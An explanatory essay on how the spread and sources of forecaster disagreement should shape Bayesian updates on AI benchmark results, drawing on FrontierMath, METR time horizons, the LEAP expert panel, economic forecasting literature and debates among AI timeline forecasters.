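# How forecaster disagreement should affect updating on AI capability evaluation results

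## Why disagreement matters when a new AI result appears

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, companies and governments use the scores to help answer larger questions, such as when AI systems will be able to carry out AI research on their own. Forecasters make numerical predictions about both the scores and the larger questions, and these predictions often differ widely. Someone who has read those forecasts and then sees a new score has to decide how much to change their mind. The forecasters' disagreement should affect that decision, but it isn't obvious whether it should make the change larger or smaller.

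In late 2024, FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, had been out for about a month and the best score on it was 2%. Then OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had reached about 25%. A survey running at the time asked people to forecast the best score at the end of 2025, which turned out to be 40.7%. According to the research group Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, so people had updated in the right direction but slightly too far. Epoch's reviewer also overshot, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. The o3 result was itself somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI had run the test, and Epoch's own best score for o3 was closer to 18.7%.

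Even the verdict "slightly too far" depends on the date of the check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts FrontierMath at 94% by September 2026. In August 2025, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%. So someone who reacted to o3 by expecting 75% would have been badly wrong about December 2025 but too cautious about September 2026.

### Who the forecasters are

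Four panels supply forecasts that anyone can compare with later results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, and the institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In 2022 the institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, including AI. Metaculus is a public website that combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the site's AI forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. The AI Digest ran the survey in the o3 story, which drew 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts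 on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues created. The project entered a forecasting programme run by a US intelligence research agency and identified its most accurate volunteers. Their skill has not carried over especially well to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*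 reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard questions, though the experts interviewed there thought AI still trails the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?"

### The rule for changing a belief

The probability that an observer gives a claim before seeing a result is the prior. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

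posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. An observer might give a 20% chance to the claim that AI will automate AI research by 2030, then see a high evaluation score. The observer thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such a score by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

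Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 imaginary futures, the claim is true in 20, and 12 of those contain the high score. It is false in the other 80, and 16 of those contain the high score. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 28 futures with the high score, or about 43%. The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes rule odds form* works through a medical test with the same odds and shows that the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two chances. An AI score with a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false is exactly as strong as evidence as one with chances of 60% and 20%.

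Two forecasters can accept the same likelihood ratio and still end up far apart. With a ratio of 3, someone who starts at 50% goes to 75%, and someone who starts at 5% goes to about 14%. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 61, although neither has reasoned badly. An observer therefore can't judge a result's strength by whether it brought the forecasters closer together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that scientists like to argue this way because people with different priors can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, for instance because they know how often such data appear when the hypothesis is true. They can look up that rate for a well-studied medical test, but nobody has a table of how often high benchmark scores precede the automation of research, so AI forecasters may disagree about the likelihood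 ratio as well as the prior. If a second observer also starts at 20% but thinks the high score is only 1.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, they end at about 22%, compared with the first observer's 43%.

### The score and the question behind it

The consensus is the median or mean of a panel's forecasts before a result comes out, and the surprise is the published result minus the consensus. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, was 62% and the outcome was 82%, a surprise of 20 points. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the median was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, a surprise of about minus 7 points. The FrontierMath result was within a point of the median forecast.

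Economists usually also divide the surprise by its typical size. Born, Dovern and Enders (2023) do this for US economic releases in *Expectation dispersion, uncertainty, and the reaction to news*. The typical surprise for GDP growth in their data is 0.76 percentage points, so growth that beats the median forecast by that much counts as a surprise of 1. This works for GDP growth because analysts have forecast it for decades, but few AI benchmarks last long enough to build up such a record. A percentage point on a benchmark also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Todd came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, and blames some of the forecasts that were too low on missing this.

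Consensus forecasts also differ between panels. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of about 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which turned out to be right. In LEAP, Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most. The same score was therefore what one group expected and more than a year earlier than the other group expected.

This still leaves open the target question, which is what the observer wants to know. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters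 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century at all, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. A time horizon of three hours can't be converted arithmetically into an arrival year, so the observer has to judge how one bears on the other.

People disagree about the link between benchmark scores and progress towards general AI at least as much as about the scores themselves. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure that progress. A higher score than both expected could change Lifland's forecast a good deal and Erdil's hardly at all.

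An impressive score can also be useless for the target question if everyone already expects it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how various results would change their probability of a three-fold acceleration in AI development. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine learning tasks, would not change it much (the likelihood ratio was close to 1), because many already expected models to max out the benchmark by 2027. If AI instead beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, both groups would raise their probabilities to similar medians, 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

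### Agreement is not certainty

Disagreement among forecasters is the distance between their central estimates, while uncertainty is the width of the range that one forecaster considers plausible. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) objected to the use of disagreement as a measure of uncertainty by economists studying inflation. Forecasters can agree closely while each is very unsure, or disagree while each is confident, and the only way to find out which is to ask them for probabilities.

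Two hypothetical panels of five forecasters predict the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. In the doubtful panel, every member predicts 50% and is 80% sure that the score will fall between 27% and 73%. In the divided panel, two members predict 30%, one predicts 50% and two predict 70%, and each is 80% sure of being within three percentage points. Both panels have a median forecast of 50%. An observer who trusts every member equally would be about as unsure after hearing either panel, with a standard deviation of roughly 18 points in each case.

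The year then ends with a score of 70%, a 20-point surprise for both panels. Everyone on the doubtful panel had allowed for 70%, so the result narrows a range they all shared. On the divided panel, two people were exactly right, and the score fell far outside the limits that three others had stated. The observer therefore learns something about whose picture of AI progress to trust, which may matter for the target question long after this benchmark is forgotten.

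When a field moves quickly, a panel of uncertain forecasters may often look confident because their estimates agree. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes how this can happen. Forecasters who all rely on old information drift towards the same long-run average, so their estimates converge while each forecaster's real uncertainty grows. The theory assumes a quantity that returns to a stable average, which AI scores do not. Still, forecasters who all extend the same six-month-old trend line will agree for much the same reason.

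### Two opposite reactions to a divided panel

If forecasters disagreed widely before a result came out, their disagreement can be read as a reason to update either more or less on it. One argument is that the question was wide open and informed people could not settle it by argument, so evidence is valuable and the observer should update more. The opposing argument is that people who follow the subject closely could not agree on what the test would show or what it would mean, so the test is probably a poor guide and the observer should update less.

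Under Bayes' rule, disagreement among forecasters can be a reason to update more on a new result or a reason to update less. An observer who gives equal trust to two camps, one nearly sure that a claim is true and the other nearly sure that it is false, starts near 50%. From there, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the observer's probability by 25 percentage points, whereas from 2% it would raise it by fewer than four. But if the camps are split because nobody knows what the test measures, the likelihood ratio should be nearer 1, and the observer should update little even from 50%.

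Born and colleagues combine the two ideas in a model of stock traders who cannot see the state of the economy and have to infer it from noisy indicators. A noisier indicator scatters the forecasts, and traders should give it less weight. They should give the same indicator more weight when the economy is more volatile, because they are then less sure of its current state. US share prices fitted the pattern, reacting more weakly after scattered forecasts and more strongly in uncertain times. The model depends on the scatter coming from noise in the indicator. AI forecasters may also disagree because they hold rival theories of how AI progress works, and in that case a clean test would help to tell the theories apart.

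People disagreed about how much to update on a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who objected that the report "is missing too much", since Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly for discounting benchmark trends, because figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it coping with much shorter tasks than the benchmark charts suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the shift towards earlier dates was right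 but late, because the companies had already been describing their pace. The sceptic was questioning the likelihood ratio, or how strongly the report counts as evidence, while Mowshowitz was criticising people for not having updated their priors sooner.

The right reaction depends on what the forecasters disagree about, so the observer first measures how far apart they are and how unsure each of them is, then looks for the source of the gap. Before the result comes out, the observer writes down what a high or a low score would change, so that the reasoning can't be fitted to the answer. Once the score is public, the observer judges how precise the score is, and only then calculates how far to move by giving the surprise a weight between 0 and 1. The observer then combines the panel's forecasts again and, some months later, checks whether the update was the right size.

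## Measuring how much forecasters disagree

The usual measure of how much a panel's forecasts differ is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each forecast and the panel's mean. Squaring gives large distances extra weight, so a single extreme forecast can dominate the result. If nine forecasters expect a time horizon of 4 hours and a tenth expects 104, the standard deviation is 30 hours, even though nine of the ten agree exactly.

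The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the forecasts, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. In the same example it is zero, which describes the panel fairly if the tenth forecaster mistyped, but not if that forecaster knows something the others don't. The range is also zero when eight people give an event a 10% chance and two give it 90%, so it can miss a large disagreement involving a fifth of the panel. When the two measures differ greatly, the observer should look at the individual forecasts and any reasons given for them.

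### Probabilities and quantities that double

Both measures also depend on the scale. Forecasts of 50% and 59% are nine percentage points apart, and so are forecasts of 1% and 10%, but the second pair disagree far more. Moving someone from 50% to 59% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, while moving them from 1% to 10% takes a ratio of 11. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), correct for this because equal distances in log-odds represent equal amounts of evidence. The earlier pair of forecasters, who started at 5% and 50% and accepted the same evidence, stayed exactly the same distance apart in log-odds.

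Log-odds measure disagreement poorly at the extremes. A forecast of 0% or 100% is infinitely far from every other forecast, and the distance between 0.01% and 0.1% is almost as great as that between 1% and 10%, though few people can tell such small chances apart. An observer can limit forecasts to between, say, 1% and 99% before measuring the spread, but these limits partly determine the result and have to be reported with it.

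For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, the natural unit for measuring disagreement is the doubling. Suppose the longest time horizon is now 1 hour and three forecasters expect 2, 4 and 8 hours by the end of next year. They expect one, two and three doublings, so the standard deviation of their forecasts is 0.82 doublings, or about 2.5 hours. If the starting point were 16 hours and they expected the same growth, the standard deviation would still be 0.82 doublings, but in hours it would be about 40. Someone who tracked the spread in hours would think disagreement had grown sixteenfold, even though the forecasters' views about the pace of progress had not changed. Doublings don't work for a quantity that can be zero or negative, and they mislead for a benchmark score near its ceiling, since even a score of 60% can't double.

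### Splitting the variance

None of these measures includes how unsure each forecaster is. To count both, imagine picking one forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from the range that this person considers plausible. Call the outcome Y, the forecaster's own mean m, and the average of all the forecasters' means M. The distance between the outcome and the panel's average has two parts:

Y − M = (Y − m) + (m − M)

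Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(Y − m)(m − M). The cross term averages out to zero, because each forecaster's outcomes fall above and below that forecaster's own mean in equal measure. What remains is the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

The first term is the uncertainty within each person, and the second is the disagreement between people. Suppose the three forecasters who expect one, two and three doublings each have a standard deviation of 1 doubling around their own estimate. The within-person variance is then 1. Their estimates are 1, 0 and 1 doublings away from the average of 2, so the between-person variance is (1² + 0² + 1²)/3, or 0.67. The total variance is 1.67, and disagreement makes up 40% of it.

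That share can change even when the disagreement does not. If the same three people became more confident and halved their standard deviations without moving their central estimates, the within-person variance would fall to 0.25 and disagreement's share would rise to 73%. An observer should therefore keep both variances as well as the percentage. The doubtful and divided panels described earlier left a listener about equally unsure, but disagreement accounts for none of the variance in the doubtful panel and about 98% of it in the divided one.

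The same formula works for yes-or-no questions, where a forecast of probability p has a variance of p(1−p). If one person says 20% and another says 80%, the within-person part is 0.16, the between-person part is 0.09, and disagreement makes up 36% of the total.

### The split among AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute applied this method to LEAP, its monthly panel. It recruited from four groups that policymakers might consult: computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and asked participants to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Experts receive about $167 for each survey and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

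For most numerical questions, the institute asks each forecaster for the three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. It fits a smooth curve to each person's values, blends the curves into one pooled distribution and splits the variance into uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them. Across all such questions in the first three surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the variance to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them.

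In one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave a central estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own range was almost as wide, with a median lower figure of 9% and a median upper figure of 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Disagreement's share of the variance rose from 35% in the forecasts for 2025 to 47% in those for 2030, while the total standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points to 22.

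The 49–51 split is approximate. Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, but the institute did not ask forecasters for anything beyond their 25th and 75th percentiles, so the estimates beyond those points depend on the shape of the fitted curves. A different family of curves could shift the split by several points. The conclusion that both parts are large is safer, because the simple ranges for the work-hours question also support it and do not require fitted curves.

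### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

Most panels publish only central estimates, so readers often have to use the spread of those estimates as a measure of uncertainty. Economists have tested this substitute for decades, because a few of their surveys also collect probabilities. Zarnowitz and Lambros used a quarterly American survey in which forecasters gave a single figure for the growth of national output and also divided 100 points of probability among ranges of growth. Between 1969 and 1981, with four or five months of the year left to run, the standard deviation of the single figures averaged 0.37 percentage points, compared with the 0.80 points that forecasters typically stated for their own uncertainty. Just over a year ahead, disagreement was larger than uncertainty, at 1.11 points compared with 0.98. When these averages are squared and added together, disagreement makes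 up roughly 18% of the total at the short range and 56% at the long range, so in this survey, as in LEAP, disagreement made up a larger share in longer-range forecasts.

Zarnowitz and Lambros also checked whether disagreement and uncertainty rose and fell together, for both output and inflation, at four forecast horizons. Four of the eight correlations were clearly positive and the other four were indistinguishable from zero, though each used only 10 to 13 years of data. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that the link might be weak partly because, when people know little about the future, many would rather stay close to the crowd and share a common error than make an eccentric one alone.

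Later studies also suggest that disagreement is a poor measure of forecasters' own uncertainty. Rich and Tracy, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found a negligible relationship between the two in the European Central Bank's survey, in both calm and volatile times. Li and Tay (2021), in *The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion*, studied American forecasts from 1992 to 2016. They found that disagreement tended to be higher when an independent index showed the economy to be harder to predict, but was unrelated to how unsure the forecasters said they were. So disagreement may still carry some information about how unpredictable the world is.

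Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, explained when the shortcut should work. They divided each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares, caused by events that nobody foresaw, and a part peculiar to that forecaster. If the two are independent, then:

a typical forecaster's uncertainty = variance of the shared errors + disagreement

Disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty when the part that forecasters share is small, as it is in stable periods, but it understates uncertainty when large common shocks are likely. Suppose a panel is forecasting a benchmark score and nobody knows whether a leading company will release its next model before the deadline. If that shared uncertainty has a standard deviation of 15 points and the forecasters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 5, their estimates will differ by about 5 points, while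 each forecast is uncertain by nearly 16.

Lahiri and Sheng's formula counts disagreement as part of each forecaster's uncertainty, while the LEAP method adds it to the uncertainty that forecasters state. Which is right depends on whether forecasters already allow for the chance that they are wrong and others are right. If they do, adding disagreement counts it twice and makes the pooled range too wide. If they are overconfident, adding it may correct for that. The LEAP report warns that pooling forecasts this way may not give the most accurate result.

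Asking for ranges has its own problems. At the start of 2014, the organisers of the American survey changed the answer boxes for inflation, lowering the top box from "above 8%" to "above 4%". The average forecaster's stated range promptly narrowed. Nothing in the economy obviously explains the narrowing, and Li and Tay worry that forecasters were responding to the change in the form.

### Small panels, selected panels and split panels

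Five forecasters are too few to measure precisely how divided a field is. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and they are a random sample from a large group whose views follow a bell curve, the whole group's standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29 points. With 60 forecasters, the range narrows to about 8.5 to 12. The result also depends on the formula. Statisticians who treat a panel as a sample of a wider group divide by the number of forecasters minus one. For the three forecasters above, this raises the between-person variance from 0.67 to 1 and the share of disagreement from 40% to 50%.

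Adding more forecasters won't help if those who respond are unrepresentative. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's recruitment lists completed a survey. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The institute gave more weight to under-represented groups and found that its aggregate results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can only correct for traits that the institute recorded, so it could miss a difference such as sceptics of AI progress being less likely to respond.

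Attrition can also look like a change in opinion. In LEAP, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. To know whether disagreement has grown, an observer should compare answers from the same people.

A median can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. In 2025 LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. The top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in more than half of the revenue from new drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. Zarnowitz and Lambros argued that when forecasts form two clusters, there may be no meaningful consensus. A later result would then surprise each cluster by a different amount, and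 its distance from the median would not measure either cluster's surprise.

Forecasters who agree on a number can still disagree about what it means. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Superforecasters therefore looked like the group most impressed by AI, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of those who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. The human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions were about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and so many AI systems take the test that one might pass by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells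 superforecasters' predictions, but the full LEAP report also recorded the dispute over what the milestone would mean.

### The scenario question

One question in LEAP's first survey failed because of its wording. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked about the share of panellists who would choose it.

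In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the error. The panellists had predicted a share of votes, which is not a probability. A presidential candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote could well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The panellist expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%. That correctly answers the question as the institute asked it, but it is eight percentage points higher than the panellist's probability of rapid progress. The two figures are certain to match only if the panellist expects everyone to choose the correct scenario in 2030.

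One of the LEAP report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that nobody can settle objectively which scenario came true and that asking people to predict the panel's verdict lets the institute reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. By 2 December the institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

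The correction fixed the description of the average, but the spread of the answers remains hard to interpret. Two panellists might both answer 50%, one because they are sure the panel will split evenly, the other because they expect a unanimous verdict but have no idea which way it will go. And if some panellists misread the question and gave their own probability, two people with identical views could have answered 20% and 28%. The institute had to drop another question, on the use of AI in schools, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

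Wording can have much larger effects than this. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The LEAP author fairly replied that this shows tiny probabilities are especially hard to elicit, but also accepted that framing affects every survey to some degree.

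Bouchard originally complained that even the survey's slow scenario was close to artificial general intelligence. In that scenario, AI completes half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and household robots load dishwashers. Bouchard thought that offering nothing slower might push everyone's answers upwards. The LEAP author replied that panellists could choose the slow scenario for anything slower still, and that some had made the opposite complaint because they thought the slow scenario had already happened.

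## Finding out what the forecasters disagree about

Two people who disagree about when AI will automate AI research may expect different scores on the next evaluation. They may also expect the same score but disagree about how much real ability it represents, or agree about the ability but disagree about how it will affect the world. Or they may start from assumptions about how progress works that no score in the next year or two could test. Each case calls for a different response to a new result, and the size of the gap between their forecasts isn't enough to identify which case applies.

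### Four sources of disagreement

A published result settles a disagreement about the score. Before METR's November report on Anthropic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The report estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That was well above Greenblatt's forecast, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz had already expected something similar, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he describes making only minor updates. Each forecaster should therefore judge how surprising a result is by comparing it with their own forecast. An observer without a forecast can use the panel's median, and can trust the people who came closest a little more next time.

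Disagreement about what a score shows is a reason to give a surprising score less weight. For example, the machine learning tasks in RE-Bench are unusually tidy. Epoch AI notes that they give quick feedback and rarely require several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Someone who thinks this difference matters could be very surprised by a high RE-Bench score and still learn little from it about when AI will automate research.

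Forecasters can also revise this conversion from scores to abilities without any change in the trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would require a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but lowered the requirement to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo then estimated, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. An observer who sees only the new date can't tell how much of the change came from faster progress and how much from the lower requirement.

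Other people accept that AI has an ability but doubt that it will change much outside the laboratory. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone an AI company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone who agrees can treat a high score as strong evidence of ability and barely change their unemployment forecast. This disagreement is irrelevant when the target question is about ability, but it may matter more than anything the benchmark measures when the question is about jobs or economic growth.

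The remaining source of disagreement is starting assumptions, such as the long-run shape of a trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. Suppose one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every four months forever, while another expects the next doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the first forecaster expects 3 doublings and the second expects 3.4, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After three years, they expect 9 and almost 22. On the second forecast, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

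Next year's result would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between these two theories, and neither forecaster should move much towards the other. The observer should keep both theories in mind and accept a wide range for the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, which brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, likewise found few near-term questions whose answers would close much of the gap between them.

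### Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, previously worked at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In 2025, Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. Lifland's median date around then was 2031.

In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then his colleague there, discussed when AI would transform the economy. Barnett expected this within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought it would take 30 to 35 years or more. They could have agreed about every benchmark score and still been decades apart, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to general AI than Barnett does, and he gave his reasons in the discussion. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* traces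 the gap to how the two interpret AI's uneven progress, and to whether acting as a capable agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. If so, a model could excel at mathematics and competitive programming while making little progress towards acting as a capable agent.

Lifland has given benchmarks more weight, though not uncritically. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws. New time horizon results helped move Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies, partly because nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace those programmers. Lifland had come to rely on benchmarks less,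 which removed some of the disagreement over what they mean.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, so the first two sources of disagreement overlap in practice. Yet Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the results for 2025. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. The 2025 scores therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the next ten years.

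Evidence about how useful AI is would bear more directly on the forecasters' disagreement. The same survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. That counts against the idea that AI systems were improving on tests without becoming much more useful, although high revenue doesn't show that AI can do research unaided.

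Lifland's co-authors also moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. METR's report drew on several kinds of evidence, including how fast Anthropic's models were improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure general progress has reason to discount that part of the estimate as well.

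### Patel's change of mind

Patel had long argued that AI systems' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness, and earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. METR's report and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to this change of view. An especially important reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

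Patel needed an argument to connect solving mathematical problems with automating AI research. AI has advanced fastest where a computer or an expert can check the answer. It is good at persistently trying many approaches and at combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel argues that AI research suits these strengths even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can run an experiment to find out. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

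Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, but conceded that current systems are still narrow and worse than people at almost everything. The forecast of recursive self-improvement depends on narrow skill at AI research being enough to produce better general systems.

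Erdil doubted that this loop would run so far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published two weeks after the essay, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors so efficiently that progress accelerates enormously with a fixed stock of computer chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thought the evidence too weak for high confidence and put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move someone from 20% to 50%, so the two are not impossibly far apart, as both said.

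Erdil gave some weight to the results that had persuaded Patel. A median of 2040 is about 15 years earlier than "another three decades" from 2025, although the definitions may differ slightly. Erdil also expected that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI does beat those games, the result will be impressive, but it will fit both forecasts and so should do little to bring the two sides together. A better test would measure whether each improvement in AI research makes the next one come faster when the number of chips stays the same.

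### How economists' disagreement divides

Economists disagree about AI at least as widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach economic growth of 18% a year. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that such disputes are mainly about how fast AI will improve, and that people largely agree about the economics. Acemoglu and Korinek's disagreement partly fits his argument, since they apply their models to AI systems with very different abilities.

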